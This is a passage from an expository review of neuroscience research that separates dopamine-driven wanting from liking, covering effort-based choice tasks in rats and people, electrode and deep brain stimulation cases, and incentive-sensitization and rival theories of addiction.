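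Binding did fall in some of the volunteers. On average, they rated the milkshake's pleasantness at 73 and their desire for more at 56, compared with 48 and 26 for people whose binding rose. The apparent link with dopamine is therefore as much with wanting as with liking. Across the whole group, neither rating was significantly related to the dopamine response. Because the changes in binding were so small, sorting people by whether it rose or fell must also have put some of them in the wrong group. PsyPost's *A popular theory about ultra processed foods and dopamine* adds that the study had no control group, so something other than the milkshake could have caused some of the individual changes.

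The timing also limits what the scans can show about liking. The second scan began 30 minutes after the volunteers started drinking, long after they had finished. In a smaller study that Darcey and colleagues discuss, ten adults sipped milkshakes inside the scanner, and dopamine rose quickly with the taste and again later. *Milkshake Acutely Stimulates Dopamine Release in Ventral and Dorsal Striatum* (Carnell, Steele and colleagues, 2023), a pilot study, also reported a release. Darcey and colleagues suspect that earlier positive results from small groups were false positives. To check whether they had missed an early response, they analysed only the first 30 minutes of the second scan, but that window still excludes the drinking.

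### Electrodes in patients

A few patients have stimulated their own brains, as Olds's rats did, and described what it was like. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began implanting electrodes in patients in the 1950s. The best known is a young man identified in the reports as B-19. He had epilepsy and depression, and Heath was also trying to change his sexual orientation.

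B-19 could press a button to stimulate his septal region, and he did so more than a thousand times in a three-hour session and protested when the researchers disconnected the device. They reported that he felt pleasure, warmth and sexual arousal, to the point of euphoria. Writers often cite the case as proof that Heath found a pleasure centre, but Berridge and the neuroscientist Morten Kringelbach argue that electrodes like these may have raised wanting without producing much pleasure. The strong urge for sex that B-19 felt while the current was on is at least as good a sign of desire as of satisfaction.

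In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose doctors had placed an electrode in her thalamus, deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. She discovered that it could also produce erotic feelings. At the worst point she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and got a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. The stimulation did not bring her to orgasm, and it made her anxious and thirsty. She sometimes begged her family to keep the device from her, then soon demanded it back.

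She pursued the current but also asked for help to stop, so her case resembles wanting in conflict with considered desire. But she reported pleasant feelings, so it isn't a clear case of wanting without liking. She may also have been pressing partly to relieve pain or the discomfort that came when the stimulation stopped.

Neither case can establish what the electrodes did. As in Berridge and Valenstein's rats, the current did not act on dopamine alone. Both patients were seriously ill, and their doctors chose which remarks to write down. Heath was looking for pleasure, and he did not test B-19 with a button that secretly delivered no current.

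Later surgeons have used deep brain stimulation, in which an implanted device delivers a steady current, to treat severe depression. In 2008 Thomas Schlaepfer and colleagues reported on three patients with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens. Soon after the current was turned on, one man said he had never seen Cologne's cathedral and planned to go, and he visited it the next day. Another patient wanted to take up bowling again. Both remarks were about things to do, not about feeling good at that moment. The patients' ratings of anhedonia also improved, but doctors assess that symptom by asking about interest and pleasure together, so the improvement could mean that they enjoyed more, wanted more, or both.

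## How dopamine governs willingness to work

A depressed patient who has stopped bowling may no longer enjoy it, or he may enjoy it as much as ever but find the trip too much trouble. Researchers can study the second possibility by offering a choice between a small reward for little work and a larger or better one for more work. They call this effort-based choice, and much of the evidence about it comes from rats.

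### Two tests for rats

John Salamone, a psychologist at the University of Connecticut, developed the two best-known tests with his colleagues. In one, a rat can press a lever five times for each preferred pellet, or eat plain laboratory chow without pressing. *Dopamine, Effort-Based Choice, and Behavioral Economics*, a 2018 review of this work by Salamone, Correa and colleagues, reports that trained rats usually press for most of their food and eat very little chow.

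After a low to moderate dose of a dopamine-blocking drug, the rats press much less and eat much more chow. They do the same when the experimenter injects the blocker straight into the nucleus accumbens, destroys the dopamine fibres there, or gives tetrabenazine, a drug that depletes dopamine.

The chow makes this test more informative than Wise's pimozide experiment. A rat that stops pressing may have lost its appetite, but these rats go on eating. By contrast, feeding rats before the session reduces their appetite, so they press less and also eat less chow. Appetite-suppressing drugs that reduce pressing don't make rats eat more chow either. When both foods are free, the dopamine-blocking doses that change the rats' choices don't change how much they eat or which food they prefer.

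Another version of the test also measured liking. Rats could press a lever seven times for strong sugar water or drink weaker sugar water without pressing. Tetrabenazine made them press less and drink more of the weak solution. But the same doses did not change which solution they preferred when neither required pressing, and did not reduce their liking reactions to sugar.

The second test uses a T-shaped maze. One arm holds four food pellets and the other holds two, and the experimenter can put a barrier in front of the four. Salamone and his colleagues varied this arrangement to find out what reducing dopamine does.

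| Arrangement | Effect of reducing dopamine |
|---|---|
| Four pellets or two, no barrier | None: rats mostly choose four |
| Four pellets behind a barrier, or two without one | Rats choose the two pellets more often |
| Four pellets behind a barrier, or nothing | Rats still climb and eat |
| Barriers in both arms (tested in mice) | None |

The first arrangement shows that the rats still prefer more food and remember where it is. The third shows that they can climb the barrier. In the last, the blocker did not affect the choice because both arms required the same effort. Lower dopamine therefore changes the choice only when the better reward requires more work and the animal has an easier alternative.

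Other experiments had mostly similar results. In *Comparison of acute treatment with delayed-onset versus rapid-acting antidepressants*, tetrabenazine made rats press less and eat more chow. Haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors, reduced pressing without affecting how much chow they ate.

### Raising dopamine in animals

A rat that already presses for nearly all its food can't show much increase in pressing. Researchers therefore test whether extra dopamine raises effort by requiring more presses for each pellet than for the one before, while leaving chow available as usual. The rats start by pressing and switch to chow when a pellet requires too many presses.

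Drugs that slow the removal of dopamine from the space between neurons make rats press a lever for longer before they give up, but drugs that do this only for noradrenaline or serotonin don't. Activating the neurons that supply mesolimbic dopamine also made rats work harder for sugar, mainly by making them start more bouts of pressing. Activating the dopamine neurons of the substantia nigra did not make them work harder.

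The results for dopamine receptors are harder to interpret. Mice that acquired extra D2 receptors in the accumbens as adults chose to work more, but *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reports that animals with too many D2 receptors worked less. The difference may be due to where the extra receptors were or how early in life they appeared.

Amphetamine doesn't raise effort in every test. *Pharmacological characterisation of the effort for reward task* reports that a middle dose made mice complete more high-effort trials. In *Refining the study of decision-making in animals*, mice had to rear up to reach a target on a touchscreen, and amphetamine alone had no effect. But it reversed the effect of haloperidol, so it may help most when dopamine signalling is low.

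### The button-pressing task

Treadway, Buckholtz and colleagues (2009), in *Worth the ‘EEfRT’?*, adapted the lever test for people. The name stands for Effort Expenditure for Rewards Task. On each round, a volunteer chooses between two tasks:

- The easy task is to press a button 30 times in 7 seconds with the index finger of the dominant hand. It can win $1.
- The hard task is to press 100 times in 21 seconds with the little finger of the other hand. It can win between $1.24 and $4.30.

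Before choosing, the volunteer sees how much the hard task offers and the chance that finishing the round will earn the money. That chance is 12%, 50% or 88%, and it is the same for both tasks. She has five seconds to decide. The game lasts 20 minutes, and a hard round takes about twice as long as an easy one. At the end, the experimenters pay out two of her winning rounds, chosen at random.

The 61 volunteers each finished at least 96% of their rounds, so everyone was able to do the hard task. The researchers also accounted for fatigue. People chose the hard task more often when it offered more money or better odds. Those who scored higher on an anhedonia questionnaire chose it less often, most clearly when the chance of winning was 50% and the hard task offered more than $3.50.

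### A formula for effort

A simple formula helps to show what might change when someone switches from the easy task to the hard one:

value = pR − kE

Here p is the chance of winning, R is the amount of money, E is the effort required and k is how heavily the person weighs effort against money. *Effects of methamphetamine on human effort task performance* (Hahn, Molla and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which E is 1 for the hard task and 0.3 for the easy one. It also allows for people being more or less sensitive to the odds and sometimes choosing the lower-valued option.

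Suppose the hard task offers $4, the easy task offers $1, and the chance of winning is 0.5.

| k | Value of hard task | Value of easy task | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 | Easy |
| 1.5 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05 | Hard |

The hard task has the higher value when 2 − k is greater than 0.5 − 0.3k, that is, when k is below about 2.1. A drug that lowered k from 3 to 1.5 would therefore make this person choose the hard task, without making her any happier to win $4.

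She would make the same switch if k stayed at 3 but each dollar became worth twice as much to her. The hard task would then be worth 4 − 3 = 1, and the easy task 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Someone who saw only her switch could not tell whether effort bothered her less or money attracted her more. Salamone's account of dopamine emphasises the first change, and incentive salience theory emphasises the second.

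Watching her make more choices may not show whether k has halved or the weight on money has doubled, because both changes favour the same task at every amount and every chance of winning. They differ only in the gap between the two tasks' values, which is 0.45 when k halves and 0.9 when the weight on money doubles. If people choose more consistently when the gap is wider, doubling the weight on money should make her choices more consistent, while halving k should have less effect.

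### Stimulants and hard choices

In 2011, Margaret Wardle and colleagues found that amphetamine made volunteers choose the hard task more often, particularly when the chance of winning was low. In *Dose-response effects of d-amphetamine on effort-based decision-making and reinforcement learning* (2020), Soder, Cooper and colleagues gave 30 volunteers the drug at two doses and again found that it made them choose the hard task more often. A formula fitted to the choices suggested that effort deterred people less when they had taken the drug.

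Hahn and colleagues tested 96 healthy adults on 20 mg of methamphetamine and on placebo. Participants chose the hard task more often on the drug, especially those who had chosen it less often in a practice session. In that group k fell, but it did not change reliably in the others. Sensitivity to the odds did not change in either group.

Two details of these results suggest that effort deterred people less on the drug. The consistency of their choices did not change significantly, although it should have risen if the drug had simply made the money matter more to them. The drug also increased choices of the hard task by about the same amount whatever that task paid, mainly when the chance of winning was 12% or 50%. If it had multiplied the appeal of the money, its effect should have been greatest when the expected winnings were largest. Neither argument is conclusive. The drug could also have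 made choices more erratic, hiding an increase in consistency, and when the chance of winning was 88%, many people may already have been choosing the hard task so often that there was little room for an increase.

Hahn and colleagues also asked how the volunteers felt. On average, the drug raised both mood and effort. The researchers expected the people whose euphoria rose most to show the largest increase in effort, but the two were unrelated (r = 0.007). Effort was also unrelated to how much people liked the drug's effect (r = −0.03).

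This is good evidence that the extra effort didn't come from euphoria. It is weaker evidence about how much the volunteers liked the reward, because nobody asked them how much they enjoyed the money. Amphetamine can make other things more enjoyable. In an experiment described in *Enhancement stimulants*, a review of why healthy people take these drugs, it raised people's enjoyment of photographs, and their facial muscles showed more smiling and less frowning at the pleasant ones.

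*Amphetamine reduces reward encoding and stabilizes neural dynamics*, a rat experiment using the T-maze, comes closer to measuring the reward itself. It found that a low dose of amphetamine made rats more willing to work, even though the reward appeared to be worth less to them.

### Differences between people

If dopamine governs willingness to work, people with a stronger dopamine response might choose the hard task more often without any drug. Treadway, Buckholtz and colleagues tested this in 25 healthy volunteers in *Dopaminergic Mechanisms of Individual Differences in Human Effort-Based Decision-Making* (2012). They scanned each volunteer after a placebo and again after amphetamine, and estimated the dopamine response from the change in receptor binding. The volunteers did the button-pressing task on a separate day, without amphetamine.

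When the chance of winning was only 12%, people with a larger dopamine response in the left caudate chose the hard task more often (r = 0.69). The correlation was 0.75 for the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that helps people compare options. At 88%, both correlations were slightly negative and not significant. In the insula, a larger response went with fewer hard choices overall, so a stronger dopamine response isn't linked to more effort in every brain region.

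The positive correlations are probably exaggerated. The researchers searched the whole brain for places where the dopamine response was related to effort, and then measured the relation in those places. In a group of 25, that procedure favours places where chance has made the relation look stronger. Amphetamine did not significantly change average binding in the prefrontal area. Depending on the region, between 12% and 50% of the volunteers showed the opposite change from the one expected.

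Later work has made the link in healthy people less certain. Castrellon, Seaman and colleagues (2019), some of whom also worked on the 2012 study, found an association between dopamine and reward discounting in clinical groups but not in healthy adults (*Individual Differences in Dopamine Are Associated with Reward Discounting in Clinical Groups*).

Parkinson's disease causes a much larger change in dopamine. According to *Neurochemical drivers of effort*, a 2026 review, patients who are off their dopamine medication choose low-effort options more often and exert less force. These effects are hard to separate from the patients' trouble with movement, but one study of early-stage, unmedicated patients helps. They squeezed a grip less hard than healthy people, particularly when the reward was small. If weakness were the only cause, they should have fallen just as far short when the reward was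 large.

### Mental effort

Concentrating on a difficult problem is also work, and people avoid it when they can. Andrew Westbrook and colleagues reported in 2020 that dopamine in the striatum makes people more willing to do it. They concluded that dopamine increases the weight people give to the benefits of mental work and reduces the weight they give to its costs. If that is right, both explanations of the switch from the easy task to the hard one could be correct.

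Chong, Fortunato and Bellgrove (2023), in *Amphetamines Improve the Motivation to Invest Effort in Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder*, tested 20 patients on and off their usual medication and found them more willing to exert effort when they were taking it.

The evidence that dopamine governs willingness to work is stronger for physical work than for mental work. In older adults, tyrosine, from which the body makes dopamine, had no overall effect on willingness to do mental work, though it reduced willingness in more impulsive people, according to *Catecholaminergic modulation of the cost of cognitive control in healthy older adults*. Salamone and colleagues report that dopamine blockers changed rats' choices about physical effort but not about mental effort.

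### Speed, time and learning

Dopamine may also affect how fast an animal works. Yael Niv and colleagues proposed a theory in which working quickly is tiring, but working slowly delays every later reward. The more reward an animal usually gets per minute, the more it loses by being slow. They suggest that the background level of dopamine tracks this average rate of reward and so sets the animal's speed.

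The review *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* describes an experiment that supports this. People responded faster when they had recently been earning more, and this link was stronger after L-dopa than after placebo. The theory also explains why losing dopamine barely affects rats that need only a few lever presses per pellet but severely affects rats that need many.

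The idea that dopamine makes time seem more valuable explains the button-pressing results less well. If that were dopamine's only effect, amphetamine should have pushed volunteers towards the easy task, which takes half as long, but they chose the hard task more often.

Learning may not fully explain how dopamine changes effort. A rat on a dopamine blocker might gradually learn that pressing isn't worthwhile, but the rats in the maze had already learned where the food was, and they still went to the larger portion when nothing was in the way. In people, Soder and colleagues found that amphetamine increased effort without significantly affecting how well volunteers learned from rewards.

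*Putting desire on a budget* reports a result supporting Salamone's argument that dopamine changes how much effort matters to an animal and not which food it prefers. Mice with raised dopamine lived in cages where they could press a lever for sweet food or eat chow freely. They worked harder for the sweet food than normal mice, pressing in longer bouts and continuing when it required more presses, but the sweet food did not make up a larger share of what they ate. This is harder to explain if dopamine makes the sweet food more attractive, because the mice should then have eaten proportionately more of it. The review proposes that dopamine controls how freely an animal spends energy. However, these mice had access to both foods all the time, and in Salamone's one-hour sessions extra dopamine does increase the share of the preferred food.

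### Doubts about the human task

*A low dosage of the dopamine D2-receptor antagonist sulpiride affects effort allocation* points out that some players of the button-pressing task choose rounds based on how long they take. Hard rounds take longer, so a player who chooses them gets fewer rounds and may win less in total. Someone who picks the easy task for this reason may still be willing to work. This is less of a problem when only two winning rounds pay out, as in the original version, because playing more rounds doesn't earn more money. But people may still play as if every win counted.

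Some volunteers don't weigh the options. Hahn and colleagues excluded ten people because, in at least one session, five always or never chose the hard task and another five made no choices. They left five more out of the modelling because their choices did not seem to depend on the odds or the effort.

Results also differ on which rounds matter. In 2009, anhedonia predicted choices best when the chance of winning was 50%, and Treadway and colleagues argued that this fitted dopamine's response to uncertainty. In 2012, dopamine predicted choices best at 12%. Researchers who can choose among three sets of odds after seeing the results are more likely to find a relation by chance, so it matters whether they chose the odds in advance.

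Anhedonia doesn't always go with low effort either. *Objective measures of reward sensitivity and motivation* compared non-patients who scored high and low on anhedonia and found no difference in how much physical force they used to win rewards.

### Depression and schizophrenia

Patients with depression show the effect more clearly. In studies that Treadway and colleagues cite, these patients were less willing than healthy people to work for money, and in another study they squeezed a handgrip less hard to win it. Yet several experiments that measured patients' pleasure directly, in one case by having them taste sugar solutions, did not find that depression reduced it.

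*Reconceptualizing anhedonia* similarly concludes that patients with depression or schizophrenia have trouble wanting rewards and learning about them, while some kinds of conscious liking seem surprisingly intact.

One symptom of schizophrenia is avolition, which is difficulty starting and continuing activities that have a goal. *Impaired Effort Allocation in Patients with Recent-Onset Schizophrenia* found that people who had only recently become ill were impaired on the button-pressing task, so years of illness can't be the only cause of the impairment.

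The claim that pleasure stays normal is less secure. *Diminished general and sexual hedonic capacity in schizophrenia*, published in 2026, reports that patients have a reduced capacity for pleasure, including sexual pleasure. The earlier results may hold for simple pleasures, such as a sweet taste, but not for others. In depression, too, a normal reaction to sugar doesn't show that a patient still enjoys time with friends.

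Drug treatments give some evidence that problems with effort are partly separate from low mood. Tetrabenazine, a drug for Huntington's disease, can cause depression and fatigue, and it makes rats less willing to work. Common antidepressants that act on serotonin did not restore the rats' willingness to work, but bupropion, an antidepressant that also slows the removal of dopamine, did. Salamone and colleagues note that the serotonin drugs help patients' mood more than their motivation, and that bupropion can work better against fatigue. The evidence is indirect because a drug, rather than depression, had reduced the rats' effort.

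### What effort measures

How many times a rat will press a lever for food depends on how hard the lever is to press as well as on the food. When experimenters raise the lever, rats give up sooner for the same food. The number of presses an animal will make for a reward is therefore not a pure measure of how rewarding it is, although researchers often treat it as one.

*Loss of effort in chronic low-back pain patients* (2025) reports that patients with long-lasting back pain make less effort on the button-pressing task. They may want the money less, or pain may have made any exertion harder. Either would lead them to choose the hard task less often, even if they enjoyed winning just as much.

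Effort shows whether a person's motivation to get a reward is stronger, at the time, than their reluctance to work for it. Motivation depends on the size of the reward, the chance of getting it and the person's current state, including dopamine. Reluctance depends on the person's strength, fatigue, pain and what else they could be doing. People usually work harder for what they enjoy, but a change in effort is not enough to show that pleasure has changed.

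## How repeated drug use increases wanting without increasing liking

People who become addicted to a drug may work harder for it every year and give up jobs, savings and friendships to get it. This growing effort doesn't mean that they enjoy the drug more. In *The psychology and neurobiology of addiction*, Robinson and Berridge (2000) write that drug-taking can increase dramatically as an addiction develops, but people don't report that the same dose gives them more pleasure than it used to. They propose that repeated use makes the wanting system more responsive without doing the same to liking.

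### The argument

Robinson and Berridge first published this explanation, incentive-sensitization theory, in 1993. It has three premises:

1. Repeated, spaced doses of an addictive drug sensitize the mesolimbic dopamine system in vulnerable people, so that it responds more strongly to the drug and its cues.
2. The change lasts for months or years after the last dose.
3. Mesolimbic dopamine drives wanting and not liking.

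If all three are true, a vulnerable person who keeps taking the drug at intervals will want it more and more, whatever happens to their liking for it. The wanting can also return long after they stop. They want that drug in particular because its cues are present whenever the dopamine system responds to it.

In Zhang and colleagues' formula for a cue's pull, sensitization works like a lasting rise in κ, so the sight of a pipe attracts the person more strongly even on a day when they have taken no drugs. The sensitized system overreacts mostly when the person meets a cue or vividly imagines taking the drug, rather than being overactive all the time, and stress or excitement can strengthen the reaction.

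The theory requires only that wanting grows out of proportion to liking, which can happen while liking stays high. Critics have often thought it also requires liking to fall. The philosopher Hanna Pickard objected that few studies had looked for a loss of drug pleasure and that those few did not seem to find one. Robinson and Berridge agree with her about the evidence and accept some blame for the misunderstanding, because a figure in their 1993 paper showed liking moderately declining. They drew it that way to accommodate colleagues who thought people raise their doses because the drug has become less enjoyable. People might also raise their doses because they have become tolerant of the drug's unpleasant or disabling effects.

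Rats, at least, can also want something that gives them no pleasure at all. A rat normally avoids an electrified rod after touching it once or twice. But when experimenters used light to activate neurons in the amygdala each time a rat encountered the rod, the rat kept returning to hover over it and touch it. It also climbed a barrier to reach the rod and sought out cues for the shocks. The same stimulation did not increase liking in other tests. Robinson and Berridge think that few human addictions, if any, are this extreme.

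### Spaced doses in rats

Researchers discovered sensitization by tracking movement, which is easier to measure than wanting. Robinson and Berridge's 2000 paper describes an experiment on rats that had lost their dopamine on one side of the brain, so amphetamine made them turn in circles. The rats received ten doses, three or four days apart, and turned more from session to session. The experimenters then gave half the usual dose to these rats and to others that had received only salt water. The rats already exposed to amphetamine turned more.

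Many drugs sensitize rats only when given intermittently, and widely spaced, fairly high doses work best. Sensitization is often clearer long after the last dose than soon after it. It varies a great deal between animals, partly with their genes, sex hormones and past stress. It can also carry over from one drug to another. For example, rats given repeated doses of amphetamine drank more alcohol three months later.

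Moving more is not the same as wanting more, and in these early studies an experimenter chose the doses. Later work found that rats that give themselves drugs also become sensitized, and that sensitization increases their pursuit of rewards. But Serge Ahmed and George Koob had shown in 1998 that rats' cocaine intake can go from moderate to excessive, and some researchers came to think that only rats with at least six hours of access a day resemble addicted people. Critics said that neither movement nor dopamine release was sensitized in such rats. That would have been a serious objection, because the theory would then have explained other patterns of drug use but not addiction.

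Other researchers then tested the long-access rats 30 days after their last cocaine and found both kinds of sensitization. Apparently, tolerance after very heavy use hides the change for days or weeks and then fades. Another answer came from copying how people take cocaine, usually in binges with pauses between them. On an intermittent-access schedule, a rat can take as much as it likes for a short time and must then wait, so its brain gets repeated spikes of cocaine. This schedule produces more addiction-like behaviour than continuous access does, whether that access lasts one to three hours or six hours and more. It also markedly sensitizes dopamine release.

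### Drug users in the laboratory

Most people who try a drug don't become addicted. Robinson and Berridge estimate that 25 to 40% of people who try heroin do. Among people whose doctors prescribe opioids for pain, under 4% go on to use them problematically. The explanation in Robinson and Berridge's incentive-sensitization theory is that only some people are vulnerable. That is plausible, given how much individual rats differ, but it makes the theory harder to test in people unless researchers can identify the vulnerable ones before they become addicted.

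Drug users' ratings of how a dose feels often don't match how hard they will work for it. In the best-known example, Marian Fischman's cocaine users kept choosing a dose they called placebo. In another study, people worked equally hard for two doses of heroin, one sniffed and one injected, but rated the "high" very differently. A drug called pergolide lowered cocaine users' ratings of feeling high and raised their ratings of wanting cocaine, yet they took just as much as before. Neither rating predicted how much they took, so reports of wanting, like reports of pleasure, can be misleading.

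Studies like these compare doses on different days but don't follow people as an addiction develops. In *Subjective Responses to Alcohol in the Development and Maintenance of Alcohol Use Disorder*, King and colleagues (2021) followed 190 light and heavy drinkers, initially in their twenties and early thirties, for ten years. They gave each person a drink with a fixed dose of alcohol on one day and a placebo on another, then repeated the tests five and ten years later. To limit the effect of expectations, they told the volunteers that the drink might contain a stimulant, a sedative, alcohol, a placebo or a mixture.

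After drinking, the volunteers rated how much they liked the effect they were feeling and how much they wanted more of what they had drunk. After ten years, 39 of the 184 people still in the study (21%) met the criteria for alcohol use disorder, the current diagnosis for problem drinking and alcohol addiction. These people had reported more liking and more wanting than the others at the first test. Over the decade, the gap in wanting grew significantly (p = 0.001). The gap in liking also grew, but not significantly.

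King and colleagues describe liking as "high and stable", which is a little stronger than their results support. In their model, the gap in liking grew about half as fast as the gap in wanting, and its p-value was 0.10 in the text and 0.07 in the table of results. The change in wanting was significant and the change in liking was not, but that doesn't show that the two changes differ, and the published analysis did not compare them directly. Only 39 people had the disorder, and half of those cases were mild. The study is good evidence that wanting grows and liking does not fall, but weaker evidence that liking stays the same.

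The result also suggests that pleasure plays a role in addiction, since the people who enjoyed alcohol most when they were young were the most likely to have a drinking problem ten years later. Robinson and Berridge don't deny this, because pleasure is a common reason people take a drug often enough to become sensitized to it.

### Parkinson's medication

Researchers can't ethically sensitize volunteers until they develop a compulsion. The closest thing to that experiment is the treatment of Parkinson's disease. Some patients, like the man at the slot machine, develop compulsions after they start drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors. The disease itself doesn't seem to be the cause, because untreated patients are less likely than other people to misuse drugs or develop compulsions.

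Estimates of how many patients are affected vary widely. Berridge gives 15% or more, whereas Robinson and Berridge's later review gives up to 45%. The estimates may differ partly because the higher one counts patients with strong new urges, which only sometimes become compulsions.

Other patients take far more of their medication, most often levodopa (L-dopa), than their doctors prescribe, and may visit several neurologists to get extra prescriptions. Doctors call this dopamine dysregulation syndrome. Researchers first assumed that patients craved the drug only when it was wearing off, as in withdrawal. They later found that the craving can continue, and even intensify, just after a dose. These patients do not like the medication more than patients without the syndrome do.

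In 2006 Andrew Evans and colleagues used brain scans to measure how much dopamine levodopa released in such patients. Patients who released more dopamine reported more compulsive wanting of the drug but not more liking for it. In a later scanning study, patients with compulsions released more dopamine than other patients when they took levodopa and looked at pictures related to their addiction.

This is strong evidence that dopamine drives wanting in people, but we can learn less from it about whether sensitization lasts. The compulsions usually decline when the dose is lowered, so much of the wanting probably depends on the drug in the body at the time. The scans are consistent with some patients' dopamine systems having become sensitized, but they were taken after the compulsions began, so they can't show whether those patients' brains had always responded more strongly.

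### Relief from withdrawal

Koob is the best-known defender of the view that people with addictions take drugs mainly to stop feeling bad. His account builds on opponent-process theory, in which the brain counters a drug's pleasant effect with an unpleasant one that restores balance. The unpleasant effect starts small, outlasts the drug and grows with repeated use.

Suppose the pleasant effect is always 10 and the opposing effect starts at 2. The first dose feels like an 8, and the user feels a little low afterwards, at −2. If months of use raise the opposing effect to 9, the same dose feels like a 1, and the low afterwards is −9. The user now takes another dose to end the low rather than for pleasure, because hardly any pleasure is left.

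Much of this is true of opioids and alcohol. They produce strong tolerance and severe withdrawal, and many people take them to avoid withdrawal. Koob also cites evidence that stress releases corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF) in the amygdala and nearby areas, and he proposes that CRF there produces the distress that drives further use.

But withdrawal and addiction don't reliably go together. Cocaine is highly addictive, yet one study of people who had stopped using it found fairly mild symptoms and no lasting disturbance of mood over 28 days. Some antidepressants cause withdrawal, but people don't take them compulsively. Rats that have stopped working for heroin start again more readily after a small dose of heroin than after a drug that brings on withdrawal. Many people relapse months after detoxification.

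Corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF) doesn't always signal distress, since pleasant food also releases it in the amygdala. When experimenters raise CRF activity there or in the nucleus accumbens, rats pursue rewards harder and don't avoid the stimulation. Withdrawal may therefore raise drug use partly by increasing wanting for the drug, as hunger increases wanting for food.

King and colleagues found that drinkers who developed alcohol use disorder went on enjoying alcohol, which is evidence against a steady loss of pleasure. The accompanying editorial, *Neurobiological Models of Alcohol Use Disorder in Humans* (2021), also stresses that the rewarding effects did not wane. King and colleagues concede that the loss might take more than ten years, or occur only in drinkers who are prone to low mood or have very unpleasant withdrawal. If so, relief from distress could explain some addictions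 and sensitization could explain others.

### A shortage of dopamine

Nora Volkow and her colleagues argue nearly the reverse of premise one. They think drug use makes the dopamine system less responsive, so that both drugs and ordinary rewards lose some of their effect. Their best evidence is that brain scans show fewer available D2 dopamine receptors in many people with addictions, and that some of these people release less dopamine than others do after taking a stimulant. *Alcohol and the Brain*, a review of brain imaging, adds that the reward system of abstinent alcohol-dependent people responds less than usual while they wait for a non-drug reward, such as money.

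Robinson and Berridge reply that drug use may cause the receptor shortage, since neurons repeatedly flooded with dopamine may compensate by removing receptors. Not every study finds a shortage, and several that do also find an exaggerated brain response to drug cues in the same people. *Alcohol and the Brain* also reports a larger response to alcohol cues and a smaller one to other rewards. The scans it describes measure blood flow, not dopamine, so they can't settle what dopamine is doing. But a weakened reward system alone wouldn't explain why a person's brain responds strongly to pictures of alcohol and weakly to the chance of winning money.

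Where researchers do the test may also matter. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving during a long flight until landing is near and they will soon be able to smoke. A hospital scanner may also be a place that the brain has learned not to associate with drugs. Cocaine users showed a sensitized dopamine response in a study where they prepared the drug with their usual equipment, but not in a study without the equipment.

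That reply could be used to explain away any negative result. It can be tested, though, because it predicts that the same person will release more dopamine in a familiar drug setting than in a neutral one. The two studies fit this prediction, but they tested different people.

### Habit

The neuroscientists Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins argue that drug use begins as a deliberate pursuit and turns into a habit. Decades earlier, the psychologist Edwin Guthrie described the simplest version of this. While he was telling a visitor that eating an apple was a good way to avoid smoking, the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. He had lit up without thinking because he always did so after eating.

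The experimental evidence comes from animals that keep seeking a reward after it has lost its value to them. As drug-seeking continues, control also seems to shift towards the upper outer part of the striatum, which is involved in well-practised sequences of movement. This explains why a person may go on seeking a drug they no longer value, which is hard to explain by pleasure.

But a sensitized urge could make an animal persist in the same way. For example, the sign-trackers that kept gnawing a lever after the food stopped coming seem to have been driven by a dopamine-dependent attraction to the cue. The upper outer striatum also plays a role in motivation as well as habits. Opioid or dopamine stimulation there makes reward cues more attractive, and cocaine users with a larger dopamine response to drug cues in that region tend to have stronger cravings.

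The main difficulty with explaining addiction as habit is that habits don't feel compulsive. Guthrie could presumably have put out his cigarette once he noticed it. Everitt and Robbins therefore proposed that addictive habits have a special "must do" quality. If that quality is a strong desire to take the drug, then excessive wanting explains the compulsion. Robbins has suggested instead that it may be more like a tic in Tourette's syndrome, with the feeling of desire added afterwards as a rationalization. Robinson and Berridge doubt that anyone experiences relapse that way.

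A person who needs heroin today may have to raise money, find a new dealer and negotiate a price, none of which is automatic. Habit can explain lighting the next cigarette from an open packet much better than it can explain crossing a city to buy more.

### Choice and compulsion

The psychologist Gene Heyman and Pickard both argue, with a good deal of evidence, that people with addictions choose to take drugs. Many people who abuse drugs in their late teens or twenties stop by their thirties or forties without treatment. People with addictions also use less, at least for a while, when they are penalized for using or rewarded for abstaining, and they often choose when to use. People who couldn't help using drugs would not do any of this. Pickard adds that people can have reasons to use a drug, such as relief from misery, that an account based on brain circuits leaves out.

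Robinson and Berridge call addiction a motivational compulsion, which works through a person's choices by making one option intensely attractive. They concede that it isn't a compulsion in Aristotle's sense, where a force such as a strong wind carries someone off and the person contributes nothing. A starving man can refuse bread several times if someone threatens him, but he thinks about it constantly and will find it nearly irresistible when he sees it. A few people born without leptin, a hormone that signals fullness, are in a similar state despite being obese, and their brains react strongly to pictures of food even after a meal.

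Resisting most urges may not be enough to stay abstinent. Suppose a woman who has stopped drinking gives in to only one urge in a hundred, and that each urge is independent of the others. Her chance of resisting 200 in a row is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. An observer who saw her on any one occasion would conclude that she could easily say no, and would be right about that occasion. Her chances improve greatly if the urges come less often or she avoids the bars where they start.

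This answers the claim that drug use can't be compulsive if people respond to incentives, but it doesn't refute Heyman's point about recovery, which counts against any theory in which addiction is permanent. Robinson and Berridge suggest that many people who quit on their own were never strongly sensitized. That may be true, but testing it would again require measuring sensitization before anyone knows who will recover.

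Both sides think that the person acts on a desire, but they disagree about whether that desire reflects what the person values. Pickard thinks drug use usually serves some purpose that makes sense from the user's perspective. On the sensitization view, people can want a drug against their considered desires and without expecting any special pleasure from it, so a learner who inferred their values from their choices would be wrong. Observing choices alone isn't enough to tell which description is right, and each may fit different people.

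### Treatments as tests

A treatment could reduce drug use by weakening wanting, by making the drug less enjoyable, or by making people ill. The theory predicts that weakening wanting is enough. To test this, a trial would have to measure craving and pleasure separately, but most trials of treatments for alcohol use disorder measure only craving and drinking.

Naltrexone, one of three drugs that US regulators have approved for alcohol use disorder, blocks opioid receptors. Its long-acting form reduces heavy drinking by about 1.2 days a month compared with placebo. Opioids increase both liking and pursuit in animals, so naltrexone could work by reducing either. Korb and colleagues found that it reduced the effort healthy volunteers made for chocolate milk but didn't change their ratings of wanting or liking. Naltrexone's effect on drinking therefore doesn't favour one explanation over the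 other.

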